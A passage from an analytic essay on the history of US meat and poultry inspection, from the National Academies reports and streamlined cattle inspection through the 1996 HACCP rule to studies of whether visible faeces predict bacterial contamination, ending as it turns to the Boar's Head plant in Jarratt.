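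or about 95 percent. Americans ate more than 4 billion chickens a year, so 1 percent was 40 million birds. The National Academies committee pointed out that this many could be contaminated without FSIS detecting it.

The calculation also assumes that contamination is spread evenly over the country, but accidents tend to happen in one place. If a bad batch of feed contaminated every bird killed over five days at a plant that killed 65,000 a day, a national sample of 300 would have about a 2.4 percent chance of including even one of those 325,000 birds. Some plants could go for years without a single test. When FSIS did find contamination, it could take a month before officials were able to act.

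The 1985 committee had criticised the programme's sample sizes, its tolerance levels and how it chose which chemicals to test for. The 1987 committee divided the chemicals into four classes by source and found adequate data on only one, the substances that farmers give to poultry on purpose. It saw no evidence in the limited data that residues were a significant threat to health, but said a comprehensive analysis was impossible. Although it criticised sensory inspection, it therefore did not fully endorse laboratory testing as FSIS then practised it.

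### Why it was too early for limits on bacteria

The committee declined to recommend a legal limit on *Salmonella* that would require rejecting poultry that exceeded it, even though laboratories can find the bacteria and inspectors cannot see them. It thought reducing bacteria was worthwhile, but that classifying raw poultry as acceptable or unacceptable by its microbes was "premature" because the data to justify such a standard did not exist.

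The National Academies committee accepted that contaminated chicken made people ill, and cited studies that attributed about 48 percent of *Campylobacter* infections to chicken. From all sources, *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* were each responsible for up to 2,000 cases of illness per 100,000 Americans a year. But nobody knew how the number of bacteria on a bird at the plant related to the number of people who later fell ill. A lightly contaminated chicken left in a warm car might cause more illness than a heavily contaminated one put straight into a hot oven. Nobody can tell how a limit on *p* in the equation above would affect illness without knowing *k* and *r*.

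The committee wanted FSIS to find out whether changes in inspection were followed by changes in disease. It recommended measuring pathogens on market-ready birds and, at the same time, counting illnesses in a defined population. Meanwhile, it wanted the industry to control the points where bacteria entered, preferably through HACCP, and labels to tell shoppers how to handle raw chicken. It noted that proper preparation could prevent almost all food poisoning from poultry, but did not think consumers should bear all the responsibility.

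One can object that a regulator need not know exactly how dose relates to disease before it sets a limit. If some plants produce much cleaner chicken than others, the regulator could require the rest to match them. This would be a standard for the plant's process, and the committee did not consider such a standard in the same terms.

A later Academy committee reviewed a model of the risk from ground beef, the kind of quantitative work that the 1987 committee had called for. According to the National Academies, the model's slaughter module dealt with how much dung and dirt from the hide gets onto carcasses, how much stays there and how it spreads through the trimmings that become ground beef. The National Academies' 2003 report *Scientific Criteria and Performance Standards to Control Hazards in Meat and Poultry* gave a prominent place to performance standards, which limit how often a plant's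 samples may contain a pathogen. FSIS had by then adopted such standards for *Salmonella*.

### 1990: the streamlined system for cattle

The third committee, at the Institute of Medicine, had the narrower job of studying the Streamlined Inspection System for Cattle (SIS-C), which FSIS was testing at five plants. FSIS had introduced streamlined inspection on fast poultry lines between 1980 and 1986 and wanted to extend it to beef. On the poultry lines, company employees took over finding and trimming defects that affected the quality of the meat but not its safety, and government inspectors supervised them. The federally mandated study of SIS-C included visits to two high-volume plants.

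The Institute of Medicine explained why the agency had chosen these plants. About a tenth of American cattle slaughterhouses handled 90 percent of commercial cattle, and the largest ones killed young feedlot animals of similar size and age. These cattle had few visible defects, so an inspector who cut and felt each one would seldom find anything. Old dairy cows were much more likely to be sick or to carry drug residues, and nobody suggested they were equally suitable.

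Under SIS-C, company staff trimmed the carcass, and a random sample of carcasses showed whether they trimmed well enough. The sampling used a CUSUM (cumulative sum) score. After each sample, the checker adds the number of defects to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the allowance is 5 and the first three samples have 7, 8 and 6 defects, the total rises from 0 to 2, then 5, then 6. When the total passes a set limit, the plant must rework its carcasses. The method is good at catching a slow decline that no single sample would reveal, but carcasses that pass before the total reaches the limit may still be dirty.

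According to FSIS's later account, the committee found that traditional inspection dealt poorly with microbes and that SIS-C would be at least as effective. In September 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Call for Revamping Beef Inspection* reported that the committee had recommended implementing SIS-C "with modifications" as part of a call for fundamental reform.

"At least as effective" is a modest standard. If traditional inspection removes almost no *E. coli* O157:H7, a system that also removes almost none meets it. The finding would support SIS-C as a cheaper way to get the same result, but it would not show that SIS-C made beef safer.

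The finding also does not seem to have rested on a comparison of bacteria. The bookseller Blackwell's reproduces a passage from the report that sets out hypotheses for FSIS to test, including whether bacterial contamination correlates with the defects inspectors can see, and whether it depends more on line speed than on the method of inspection. If these questions were still open, nobody could yet have known how SIS-C affected bacteria.

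The committee suggested a preliminary study to find out how many samples a proper test would need. The number is large for beef because *Salmonella* is rare on the carcasses. If 1 percent of carcasses were contaminated under one system and 2 percent under the other, researchers would have to sample about 2,300 carcasses under each to detect the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference. A much smaller trial could easily fail to detect it.

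The committee had reservations about HACCP too. It noted that FSIS had committed to HACCP in 1989 without clear evidence that all its staff understood the system, and that each plant and product would need its own plan. It called zero risk a worthy but unachievable target, and recommended the "appropriate portions" of HACCP.

### The inspectors' testimony

The committee interviewed 24 FSIS food inspectors and received sworn affidavits from more than 50. Some supported SIS-C, but many criticized it. The committee found it disheartening that the system's harshest critics were FSIS's own employees. Their objections appear in the National Academies' *Summary of Verbal and Written Testimony by FSIS Inspectors*.

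Many of the inspectors' comments were about examinations they no longer made. They had stopped feeling tongues, hearts, diaphragms and gullets, and they no longer directed the trimming. Workers now split the carcass after the last inspection station instead of before it, so inspectors saw the inside properly only if the carcass was in the random sample. Several wanted an inspector back at the end of the line, just before the wash.

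Other objections were about the company staff who had taken over the work. Inspectors said that trimmers had little training and high turnover, and that many did not speak the language in which they were trained. Quality control employees belonged to profit-sharing schemes, and some inspectors alleged that managers pushed or intimidated them into putting speed before sanitation. Inspectors also complained that the CUSUM limit was too high, that some lines ran so fast they were hypnotic, and that FSIS tended to take the company's side in disputes.

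The committee believed the inspectors were sincere, but it could not investigate the specific incidents. It noted that many of the problems could also occur under traditional inspection. Both systems used washing, which inspectors blamed for spreading bacteria and hiding faecal stains. Inspectors also complained that many lots of cattle never appeared in the sample. The committee thought they might have misunderstood sampling, which was meant to monitor the process, not to catch every bad carcass.

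That reply addresses the statistics but not the complaint about incentives. Sampling can monitor a process only if the people who record the defects do so honestly and the plant acts on the score. Inspectors were in the best position to see whether this happened. But they also had a stake in the outcome, because they expected SIS-C to mean fewer inspectors, and people who volunteer affidavits are not a random sample of the workforce. Their testimony is good evidence that the system gave companies opportunities to cut corners, but it cannot show how often companies did so or whether more people fell ill. The inspectors agreed that industry should take more responsibility for the quality of its product, but thought that SIS-C gave it unchecked freedom.

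Consumer groups shared their fear that SIS-C was deregulation and would harm the public by letting plants speed up their lines. Congress ordered FSIS to stop the trials at all five plants, which left the scientific question unsettled.

### How FSIS summarised the reports in 1995

Five years later FSIS proposed requiring HACCP in every meat and poultry plant and cited all three reports in support. Its summaries fairly represent the direction of the Academy's advice but leave out most of the qualifications.

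| Report | In FSIS's summary | Not in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A "blueprint for change": concentrate on pathogens and require HACCP in all plants | Existing data could not show whether inspection protected health; no move to less-than-continuous inspection without a detailed risk analysis |
| 1987 | Assess risks; monitor critical control points, preferably through HACCP | Prepare to move away from sensory inspection of each bird; too early for microbial limits on raw poultry |
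| 1990 | Sensory inspection is not fully effective; concentrate on the most significant health risks | The inspectors' testimony; effects on bacteria still to be tested |

FSIS mentioned the finding on SIS-C elsewhere in the proposal, in its history of inspection, but without the modifications that the committee had wanted.

The omission about microbial limits is the most awkward, because the same proposal included daily testing in slaughterhouses and targets for reducing pathogens. FSIS had a reasonable defence, though readers of the summary would not have known that one was needed. By 1995 it had begun national surveys of bacteria on carcasses, which the 1987 committee had lacked. It also meant to use the targets to judge a plant's process, whereas the committee had objected to passing or failing the product itself.

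FSIS left out points that were inconvenient for reform, but it also left out the most radical recommendation in the three reports, the shift away from inspecting every bird. In 1995 it was proposing to add HACCP to carcass-by-carcass inspection, which the law still required, and it said it was strongly committed to carrying out that law.

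## How did reformers turn the finding into a case for company responsibility?

Proposals to hand some of the inspectors' work to companies began before the Academy reports, in the 1970s, when USDA was looking for ways to save money. The argument about invisible bacteria became their main justification only later.

### Cheaper inspection, 1976–1980

In the 1970s USDA had more meat to inspect and a tighter budget. The volume of ham, sausages, frozen dinners and other processed products had almost quadrupled since 1946. States could also hand their inspection programmes over to the federal government, and as they did, USDA had to cover more plants. FSIS later explained that the agency had to drop some inspection activities or carry them out differently.

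In September 1976 USDA hired a management consulting firm, Booz, Allen and Hamilton, to find cheaper ways of inspecting meat and poultry that would protect consumers equally well. By FSIS's account, the consultants wanted plants to take over some of the inspectors' responsibilities through their own quality control, while inspectors verified the plants' work. FSIS proposed much the same division of labour in 1995. Although USDA had hired them to cut costs, the consultants also addressed bacteria by recommending microbiological criteria for finished products and chlorine in the water that chills poultry.

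Consumer groups and some inspectors opposed the plan because they thought the government was abdicating its responsibility. Companies also objected because they expected the changes to raise their costs and push up prices. USDA adopted only some of the recommendations.

USDA's 1978 report *A Strengthened Meat and Poultry Inspection Program* argued that poultry inspection dated from a time before large companies controlled every step from breeding to marketing. It said these companies had overcome many of the old diseases, so most of the carcass examination was no longer needed to protect public health. USDA thought the examination was still useful for keeping unappetising meat off the market, as consumers expected.

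This argument is about disease that inspectors can see, and is separate from the argument about bacteria. If visible disease is rare, USDA can save money by inspecting less, whether or not plants do anything about *Salmonella*. Someone has to control *Salmonella* if it is common, but that isn't a reason to remove inspectors. Later reformers usually made both arguments together, which made this difference easy to miss.

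USDA began with processing plants, where inspectors had never examined every item. GAO had recommended in December 1977 that the frequency of inspection depend on the plant. In 1980 USDA introduced a voluntary programme called Total Quality Control. To join, a company had to design a system for monitoring its own production and get USDA to approve it. The inspector then relied mainly on the company's records and checked them against what he or she saw in the plant, instead of gathering all the information first-hand. This saved time in many plants, but an inspector still had to visit at least once a day.

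### Streamlined poultry lines and a lapsed law

Starting in 1980, streamlined poultry inspection applied the same idea to slaughter by leaving quality defects to company employees. FSIS thought it could trust them because companies increasingly sold chicken under their own brand names and would want to protect their reputations by removing bruises and other visible flaws.

That reasoning is plausible for flaws that shoppers can see, but it fails for bacteria. FSIS explained in 1995 that people who fall ill often can't tell which food was responsible, or whether it was food at all. So they don't blame the shop, the shop doesn't blame its supplier, and the supplier has little reason to spend more than the minimum on controlling pathogens. A brand name might justify letting a company trim its own chickens, but the company needs some other pressure, such as a government limit, to control its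 own *Salmonella*.

Consumer groups and inspectors objected to streamlined poultry inspection for much the same reasons they later opposed the cattle trials. They also complained that nobody had tested the new procedures adequately or objectively. The system survived for poultry, and by the mid-1990s some lines ran at 91 birds a minute.

In 1986, Congress passed the Processed Products Inspection Improvement Act, which for six years let FSIS decide how often to inspect a processing plant based on the risk that the plant and its products presented. FSIS could stop daily visits to a plant with a good record and send the inspector to a riskier one. According to GAO's *Risk-Based Inspections and Microbial Monitoring Needed for Meat and Poultry* (1994), FSIS ran three limited pilot tests but otherwise never used the power, which lapsed on 10 November 1992.

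FSIS had proposed rules to put the Act into effect, but it withdrew them for lack of support. Consumer groups and some FSIS employees opposed the rules because they saw them as a cut in inspection. Companies liked the idea but doubted that FSIS would carry it out well. John Harman, who directed GAO's work on food, blamed a lack of trust. In *Building a Scientific, Risk-Based Meat and Poultry Inspection System* (Harman, 1993), he told Congress that union representatives and consumer groups thought FSIS had not clearly shown how its changes would benefit public health. They believed it wanted to help industry by inspecting less and speeding up the lines.

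They had some reason to think so, because USDA had repeatedly proposed between 1976 and 1986 that inspectors do less, and the savings were much easier to demonstrate than any improvement in safety.

### The price of one more second per bird

By 1993 FSIS was spending about $558 million a year, and 82 percent of it went on staff. GAO worked out how the agency used its 10,750 or so staff years (one staff year is a full-time job for a year):

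| Work | Staff years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examining carcasses after slaughter | 5,018 | 47% |
| Other slaughter duties, such as checking live animals and sanitation | 1,513 | 14% |
| Inspecting processing plants | 2,203 | 20% |
| Managing the inspectors | 737 | 7% |
| Other offices, including laboratories | about 1,280 | 12% |

FSIS spent two-thirds of its time on two legal requirements, examining every carcass and visiting processing plants daily. GAO called these requirements inflexible, although the daily visit was only FSIS's interpretation of the law. FSIS defended the daily visits by arguing that staff and products often changed between shifts, so an inspector who saw one shift could not vouch for the next.

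The visits were an expensive way to inspect low-risk plants. More than half of the 5,906 processing plants made a million pounds of product or less a year, too little to occupy an inspector full-time. Most inspectors on patrol assignments covered three to six plants and spent about 80 minutes a day travelling between them. This travel took up 240 staff years and cost $8.1 million in salaries and another $11 million in expenses.

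The number of birds that inspectors examined on the slaughter lines rose 54 percent, from 4.4 billion in 1981 to 6.8 billion in 1992, while the size of FSIS's staff hardly changed. FSIS moved some inspectors from processing to slaughter but told GAO it was still about 300 short. GAO expected FSIS to need another 460 by 1997 to keep up with the industry's growth.

The inspectors' union and consumer groups wanted slower lines to give inspectors more time with each bird. GAO calculated that raising inspection time from two seconds per bird to three would require 1,030 more inspectors. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. One extra second for each of 6.8 billion birds is about 1.9 million hours, or 908 full-time jobs of 2,080 hours a year. FSIS also needed one relief inspector for every seven regular ones, to cover breaks, leave and training, which brings the total to about 1,040.

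Hiring that many inspectors would have been a large increase for FSIS but would have added little to the cost of each chicken. GAO gave the average salary of a processing inspector as $33,800. If slaughter inspectors earned the same, the extra second would have cost about $35 million a year in salaries, or half a cent per bird. Benefits, and perhaps lost production on slower lines, would have raised the total. Even so, Congress could have afforded the extra second if it had thought it worthwhile.

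Harman told Congress in 1993 that no number of inspectors could see pathogenic bacteria. FSIS had just announced that it would hire 160 more inspectors after the hamburger outbreak. He thought this might ease the workload and restore some public confidence, but would not correct the underlying fault. He also reported FSIS's own estimate that it spent half its resources on quality, economic fraud and other matters unrelated to safety.

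Harman was right that extra time would not reveal *Salmonella*. The staffing figures are weaker evidence for the rest of his case. They show how much inspection cost, but GAO had no measure of how much illness inspectors prevented, or how much illness spending the same money elsewhere would prevent. Work unrelated to safety was not necessarily waste either, since Congress had passed the meat and poultry laws partly to stop fraud.

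GAO recommended that FSIS require HACCP in every plant, with specific requirements for microbial testing. It asked Congress to change the statutes so that FSIS could send its inspectors where the risks were greatest. USDA agreed that the system had to change, but said only that more flexibility in using its staff "may be important".

### The argument FSIS made in 1995

When FSIS proposed mandatory HACCP in February 1995, it brought the scientific and administrative arguments together. Its reasoning can be set out in six steps:

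1. Microorganisms are the most serious hazard in meat and poultry. *(Scientific)*
2. Inspectors cannot see, feel or smell them. *(Scientific)*
3. Preventing contamination works better than finding and correcting it afterwards. *(Partly scientific, partly about cost)*
4. The constant presence of government inspectors blurs the line between the company's responsibility for safety and the government's. *(Institutional)*
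5. FSIS has limited staff and spends too much of their time on badly run plants. *(About money)*
6. Companies must therefore control the hazards in their own plants, while FSIS sets standards and verifies that companies meet them. *(Conclusion)*

The surveys of healthy carriers and finished chickens strongly support the two claims about bacteria. The claim about prevention is truer of some kinds of meat than others. In one of FSIS's examples, a company that cooks poultry bologna to 160°F (71°C) kills the pathogens in it and can prove that it did so with a thermometer and a written record. FSIS had already found *Salmonella* in only about 0.1 percent of samples of cooked, ready-to-eat products.

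FSIS acknowledged that no step in beef slaughter reliably eliminates pathogens, so a plant can only try to keep contamination low. The agency's example for gutting allowed no visible dung, stomach contents, urine or abscesses on a carcass. Its example for skinning allowed up to 20 percent of carcasses to have defects before the plant had to act. Company employees would judge both by eye. HACCP might still help, because an employee who sees a torn gut can clean the carcass and correct the cause at once. But HACCP's success with cooked meat is not good evidence that it would work as well with raw meat.

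Without a conclusive trial, FSIS cited wide agreement among officials, companies, consumers and scientists, and the experience of plants that already used preventive systems. In its economic forecast, FSIS went much further and assumed that its reforms would prevent 90 percent of the illness caused by four of the main pathogens in meat and poultry. It reached this figure by supposing that 10 percent of contamination happened after meat left the plant and that HACCP would eliminate practically all the rest.

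On that assumption, HACCP would bring health benefits worth $6 billion to $24 billion over 20 years, at a cost of $2 billion. The assumption was very optimistic for raw meat, but even if HACCP prevented only a third as much illness as FSIS expected, the lowest estimate of the benefits would equal the cost.

The claim about blurred responsibility concerns behavior, so microbiology cannot confirm it. FSIS thought that some companies treated the inspector as their quality control department, waiting for the inspector to find the dirt and assuming that anything the inspector did not object to could continue. FSIS was also making unannounced visits to 1,000 plants. In the first 551 reviews, its staff found 1,340 serious deficiencies, about 60 percent of them involving sanitation.

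These figures show that many plants were dirty while inspectors were working in them, but not why. Managers may have left cleaning to the inspector, as FSIS believed, or they may have known that the penalties were weak or that the inspector was too busy to notice. Someone who favoured more inspection could cite the same figures. FSIS wrote only that the inspector's presence "may" have encouraged companies to rely on it. It did not propose to remove inspectors, so it was counting on written duties and company records to make responsibility clear while inspectors were still in the plants.

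The point about limited staff was sound as long as the budget stayed flat. With more money, the agency might not have had to choose between carcass inspection and other work.

FSIS said that under any system someone would still have to keep diseased animals out of the food supply and remove visible faeces, and it did not conclude that carcass inspection should end. HACCP would give inspectors additional tasks, such as reading company records, observing the process and taking samples. If company employees ever took over inspectors' tasks, FSIS would need a way to verify that they were equally rigorous. It also raised the possibility of legal protection for employees who reported problems, acknowledging that a company might punish them.

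### Michael Taylor and the inspectors' jobs

After the hamburger outbreak, the Secretary of Agriculture told Russell Cross, then head of FSIS, to design an inspection system based on science, and Cross recommended one built on HACCP. Michael Taylor, a lawyer who had worked on food safety at the Food and Drug Administration, inherited that plan when he succeeded Cross. He also became USDA's acting undersecretary for food safety. Taylor announced the 1995 proposal, defended it in public and had final authority over what the rule would say.

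Taylor's contribution was to insist on measurable results. He argued that without performance standards, FSIS would have no solid basis for judging whether a plant's HACCP plan was adequate. Measuring results addressed a weakness in leaving control to companies, since a plant could follow a poor plan perfectly. He also refused to exempt small companies.

Taylor was less consistent about what would happen to the inspectors. *Science Is Golden*, Krizner's article in the trade magazine *Meat Marketing & Technology*, quoted him as saying that the proposal was "not about reducing the number of inspectors". In April 1995 he wrote to FSIS employees that HACCP would expand their roles, and that he strongly supported examining each carcass to remove diseased animals and visible filth. On 11 July he wrote to David Carney, the head of the inspectors' union, that the new rules and pressure on the budget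 might force FSIS to reduce the number of inspectors.

According to Krizner and Aylward's *Inspection Under the Microscope* (1995), Carney had supported the proposal but then threatened to fight it if its main purpose was to cut jobs. Taylor and the new Secretary of Agriculture, Dan Glickman, met him in August and regained his support. Glickman assured him that the goal was to modernise inspection. At about the same time, USDA offered FSIS employees early retirement.

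The letters do not prove that Taylor's scientific case was a pretext for cuts. HACCP would create new work for inspectors, though a shrinking budget could still leave fewer people to do it. But after nearly twenty years of proposals to save money on inspection, inspectors could reasonably suspect that their employer still wanted the savings.

### A divided industry

Almost everyone in the industry said they supported HACCP. The disagreement was over whether it should replace government inspection of carcasses or be added to it.

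The American Meat Institute, the largest trade association, wanted to abolish visual carcass inspection. Its president, Patrick Boyle, said the system needed "a total overhaul", including new legislation. Krizner reported that the industry was expected to lobby Congress to replace government carcass inspectors with plant employees. Many companies complained that FSIS was adding an expensive new system without removing any of the old rules, and called the proposal the "mega-reg".

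Thomas Billy, associate administrator of FSIS, answered that the agency could not stop inspecting carcasses visually even if it wanted to, because the law required these inspections.

IBP, a giant meatpacker based in Nebraska, disagreed with the Institute. It strongly supported carcass-by-carcass inspection aimed at removing meat that endangered health, and said HACCP could not replace the visual detection of animal disease. According to Krizner and Aylward, this disagreement was one reason IBP left in 1995, which cost the Institute $162,000 a year in dues.

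IBP and the Institute both accepted that inspectors could not see bacteria and that plants needed HACCP. They disagreed about whether diseased animals were still dangerous enough to justify an inspector at the line, a question the finding about bacteria could not settle.

Small companies worried more about the cost. The American Association of Meat Processors said the proposal could put 85 percent of small processors out of business, and the federal Small Business Administration wanted an exemption for at least the smallest. The association's director, Steven Krut, said in early 1995 that it was "heartbreaking" that USDA would not dismantle the existing system. By August he was saying that his members supported carcass inspection in slaughterhouses. He may have wanted to get rid of other parts of the system, but many of his members also had little to gain from replacing a government inspector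 with staff they would have to pay themselves.

In June several trade associations petitioned USDA to negotiate the rule with them. James Walsh, a Republican congressman, then amended a spending bill to force USDA to do so. The department avoided this by agreeing to hold more public meetings and to review its existing regulations for conflicts with HACCP.

### The rule of 1996

FSIS published the final rule on 25 July 1996, after receiving about 7,500 written comments. The rule has four elements:

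1. **Sanitation procedures.** Every plant must write down how it keeps its premises and equipment clean, and follow the procedures.
2. **Tests for generic *E. coli*.** Slaughter plants must test carcasses for this usually harmless gut bacterium, an indicator organism that shows whether they are keeping faeces off the meat.
3. ***Salmonella* performance standards.** Slaughter plants and plants that make raw ground meat must keep *Salmonella* below the national baseline for each type of product. FSIS takes the samples and does the tests.
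4. **HACCP.** Every plant must have a HACCP plan for each of its processes.

Sanitation procedures and *E. coli* tests became compulsory in January 1997. HACCP and the *Salmonella* standards followed in January 1998 for plants with 500 or more employees, in January 1999 for smaller ones, and in January 2000 for plants with fewer than 10 employees or less than $2.5 million in annual sales. FSIS (1996) expected the January 1998 deadline to bring 75 percent of slaughter production under HACCP.

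FSIS had proposed requiring every slaughterhouse to treat carcasses with an antimicrobial, such as hot water or a mild acid, and to cool them within fixed times. Critics pointed out that this contradicted the principle that companies should design their own controls. FSIS agreed and dropped both requirements from the final rule, so companies could choose their methods as long as they met the standard.

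The final rule, however, gave the government a larger direct role than first planned in *Salmonella* testing, the measure that mattered most for enforcement. Under the proposal, companies would have tested their own products daily to show that they were meeting the targets. Under the final rule, FSIS did the testing that decided whether a plant complied. Companies tested only for generic *E. coli*, and FSIS used those results as a guide alongside other evidence.

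In most other respects the rule gave companies more freedom. Inspectors had previously approved many production decisions, and FSIS had required companies to get its approval for blueprints and equipment before using them. Under the new system, FSIS wrote, "industry assumes full responsibility for production decisions and execution". FSIS would not approve HACCP plans in advance, although consumer groups and the union had told GAO that this worried them. Inspectors would review each plan and check whether it worked, and a plant with an inadequate plan would have to correct it or face enforcement.

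FSIS put the cost to industry at $305 million to $357 million over the first four years and about $100 million to $120 million a year after that, roughly half its estimates for the proposal. It valued the health benefits at $990 million to $3.7 billion a year.

Inspectors continued to examine each carcass, but FSIS planned to reduce the number of inspection tasks so that they could concentrate on the greatest risks. It also said it would re-examine what inspectors did at the slaughter line, given the improvements it expected from HACCP.

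## Does visible dirt reveal invisible contamination?

Defenders of traditional inspection accepted scientists' point that bacteria are invisible, but argued that these bacteria reach meat in dung, spilled gut contents and dirt from the hide, all of which an inspector can see. When an inspector makes a plant cut away a smear of dung, they argued, this also removes the bacteria in it.

According to the National Academies, many of the inspectors who gave evidence to the Academy in 1990 wanted to look closely at every carcass and saw random sampling as an obstacle.

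In *Key Facts* (1996), a fact sheet published with the HACCP rule, FSIS described a "direct and substantial link" between insanitary practices in plants and the likelihood that pathogens would contaminate the meat. The agency wanted plants to find their own dirt, using the written sanitation procedures that the rule required, rather than have inspectors do more of the looking.

The fact sheet gives no figures for the link. Its claim could mean that a dirty carcass is more likely to carry a pathogen than the clean one next to it, or that a dirty plant produces more contaminated meat than a clean plant. Trimming individual carcasses makes meat safer only if the dirty ones carry more bacteria, but stopping a line or closing a plant can make sense even if they don't.

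### Dirty chickens and clean ones

On individual chickens, the link between visible dirt and invisible contamination is weak. Jiménez, Salsi and colleagues (2002), in *A comparison between broiler chicken carcasses with and without visible faecal contamination*, tested birds from a commercial slaughter line just after gutting. They found *Salmonella* on 20.8 percent of the birds with visible faeces and 20 percent of the birds without. A study with fewer than about 290 birds of each kind can't reliably detect a moderate link, such as a difference between 20 and 30 percent, but it is less likely to miss a link strong enough to make visible faeces a useful test for *Salmonella*.

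Laboratory counts of other bacteria did no better. When the same researchers used counts of generic *E. coli* and two broader groups of gut bacteria to predict which birds had *Salmonella*, they were wrong 33 to 60 percent of the time. The limits of sight are therefore only part of the problem. *Salmonella* is unevenly distributed, and even an exact measure of the faecal bacteria on a bird is a poor guide to whether the bird carries it.

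A larger European study measured the amount of bacteria instead of testing for a pathogen. Cibin, Mancin and colleagues (2014), in *Usefulness of Escherichia coli and Enterobacteriaceae as Process Hygiene Criteria in poultry*, took neck skin from 3,777 chickens at seven slaughterhouses, half after gutting and half after chilling. They counted *E. coli* and the family it belongs to, the Enterobacteriaceae, and recorded how dirty each bird looked. They concluded that an inspector could pick out dirty birds after gutting but would very probably miss the birds with high counts.

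This failure is almost inevitable because only 97 of the birds looked dirty. Suppose an inspector ought to catch the tenth of the birds with the highest counts, about 378 birds. Even if all 97 were in that group, an inspector relying on visible dirt would find only about a quarter of it.

Small specks of faeces also add fewer bacteria than one might expect, because the skin of a slaughtered chicken already carries millions. Libera, Lipman and Berends (2023), in *Small Contaminations on Broiler Carcasses Are More a Quality Matter than a Food Safety Issue*, estimated the difference with a computer simulation. It repeated the same sum many times, using published bacterial counts and specks that weighed between 1 and 10 milligrams. For a typical bird, their results work out as follows:

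| Bacteria on the whole bird | Without a speck | With a speck | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 3.2 million | 5.8 million | 82% |
| Enterobacteriaceae | 9.4 million | 13.1 million | 40% |
| *Campylobacter* | 1.6 million | 1.8 million | 17% |
| All bacteria that grow in air | 22.6 million | 22.6 million | almost none |

Specks of bile, grease or food from the crop raised the counts by about 2 percent at most.

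The *Campylobacter* row matters most for health, and it shows a small increase. But the simulation covers only specks of faeces. On the same figures, a full gram would contain about 275 million *E. coli*, 86 times as many as the whole bird carried before, so an inspector who spots a bird smeared by a torn gut has found contamination that raises the count.

### Dirty cattle

The evidence is stronger for beef. In *Visual evaluation of cattle cleanliness and correlation to carcass microbial contamination*, researchers scored live cattle at a slaughterhouse from 1 (very clean) to 5 (very dirty). They picked 15 animals at random from each category and sampled their hides and carcasses. Dirtier animals had more bacteria on both, including more *E. coli*. Carcasses from the three dirtiest categories were more likely to exceed European Union limits.

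The difference between the species probably comes from how plants slaughter them. Chickens share scalding water and plucking machines, which even out the bacteria between birds, and their skin stays on the carcass. Each steer carries dirt on its own hide, and the surface underneath stays almost clean unless the outside of the hide touches it.

Even so, the cattle study does not quite test line inspection, because the researchers scored living animals, while a line inspector looks for dirt on a skinned carcass. They also counted general and indicator bacteria, not *E. coli* O157:H7, and 75 cattle is a small sample. Their results best support checking cattle before slaughter and dealing with the dirtiest ones, which a company employee could do as well as an inspector.

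None of these results necessarily applies to pork. Plants usually scald pigs and leave the skin on, as they do with chickens, but pigs are large and workers gut them one at a time, as they do with cattle.

### A bad carcass or a bad shift

Visible dirt can be useless for choosing between two chickens and still be useful for judging how well a plant is running. Suppose a plant slaughters 1,000 chickens on each of two shifts. On the good shift the machines work properly. On the bad shift they tear intestines and the scalding water is filthy. The numbers here are invented:

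| | Good shift | Bad shift |
|---|---|---|
| Birds with visible faeces | 10 | 100 |
| Of these, birds with *Salmonella* | 1 | 30 |
| Birds without visible faeces | 990 | 900 |
| Of these, birds with *Salmonella* | 99 | 270 |

Within each shift, soiled and clean-looking birds are equally likely to carry *Salmonella*, at 10 percent on the good shift and 30 percent on the bad one. If the plant throws away all 100 soiled birds from the bad shift, 30 percent of that shift's remaining birds still have *Salmonella*. But a supervisor who notices that soiled birds have become ten times as common can repair the machines and change the water, which might lower the risk for every bird that follows.

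If the two shifts were combined, *Salmonella* would appear on 28 percent of the soiled birds and 20 percent of the others. This gap comes entirely from the difference between the shifts, not from a link between dirt and *Salmonella* on individual birds.

Cibin and colleagues found some evidence that problems an inspector can see affect bacterial counts. Ruptured intestines in a batch of birds affected the *E. coli* counts after gutting, and the presence of rejected birds in a batch affected the counts of both groups of bacteria after chilling. The plucking method and the weight of the birds also affected the counts. These were all counts of indicator organisms, though. The amount of *Salmonella* in a plant also depends on how many infected birds arrive from the farm, and even a tidy plant can receive a badly infected flock.

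If dirt is mainly a sign of how the process is running, an inspector does not need to see every bird. A sample of about 50 would usually reveal a rise in soiled birds from 1 percent to 10 percent. This part of the defenders' argument supports keeping trained inspectors in the plant, but offers little support for the rule that they inspect every carcass.

### Zero tolerance

American rules allow no visible faeces on a carcass, a policy called zero tolerance. FSIS tightened enforcement for beef in 1993, after the hamburger outbreak, and applies the same limit to stomach contents and milk. Since 1997 a poultry regulation has required plants to keep any bird with visible faeces out of the chilling tank.

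The main reason for the policy is that faeces carry pathogens that inspectors cannot see. The policy is also practical. An inspector can apply it in seconds, while a laboratory test takes a day or more, and a limit of zero avoids arguments on a moving line over how large a smear is acceptable. Poultry plants that chill birds in water have a further reason, because hundreds of birds share a tank and faeces from one can reach the rest.

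Despite its name, the policy allows any amount of faeces that is too small or too well hidden to see, and any number of bacteria. The simulation by Libera and colleagues suggests that removing small specks from a poultry carcass does little to make that bird safer. The rule may do more good by giving plants a reason to avoid tearing intestines. The case for applying it to each carcass is stronger for beef, because dung from the hide lands on a clean surface.

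### What washing removes

A plant can comply by keeping faeces off the carcass or by removing them afterwards. Beef plants generally cut away the soiled patch, or clean small areas with steam and suction. Poultry plants may wash the bird instead.

Water washes away visible solid matter, but many bacteria stay in the film of water on the skin, in its folds and in the empty feather follicles. The run-off carries others down the carcass or splashes them onto the next one. This is why the inspectors complained to the Academy about washing. Jiménez and colleagues also sampled birds after a spray wash and after chilling, and still found *Salmonella* at both points, whether or not the birds had visible faeces.

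Washing and chilling can lower bacterial counts. Cibin and colleagues generally found lower counts after chilling than after gutting, and *Salmonella* fell sharply between plucking and chilling in FSIS's 2022 samples. But visible dirt may disappear long before the bacteria do. Inspectors can judge how well a plant guts its birds by looking at the carcasses before the wash, but a later inspection mostly shows how well the plant washes them.

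### What inspectors saw at Jarratt

The best-known recent argument about visible dirt concerns a processing plant, not a slaughterhouse. Boar's Head, an American brand of deli meat, made ham, bologna, hot dogs and liverwurst at a plant in Jarratt, Virginia. Cooking kills *Listeria*, so the danger was that cooked meat could pick up the bacteria from a wet surface or a dirty machine before workers packed it. The plant relied on cleanliness alone to prevent this, and did not treat the meat again after cooking or add anything to slow the growth of *Listeria*.

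Virginia state inspectors worked in the plant on behalf of FSIS under a long-standing cooperative agreement. Their records of problems, including repeated reports of standing and dripping water, go back to at least 2019 (Beach, 2026, *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak*).

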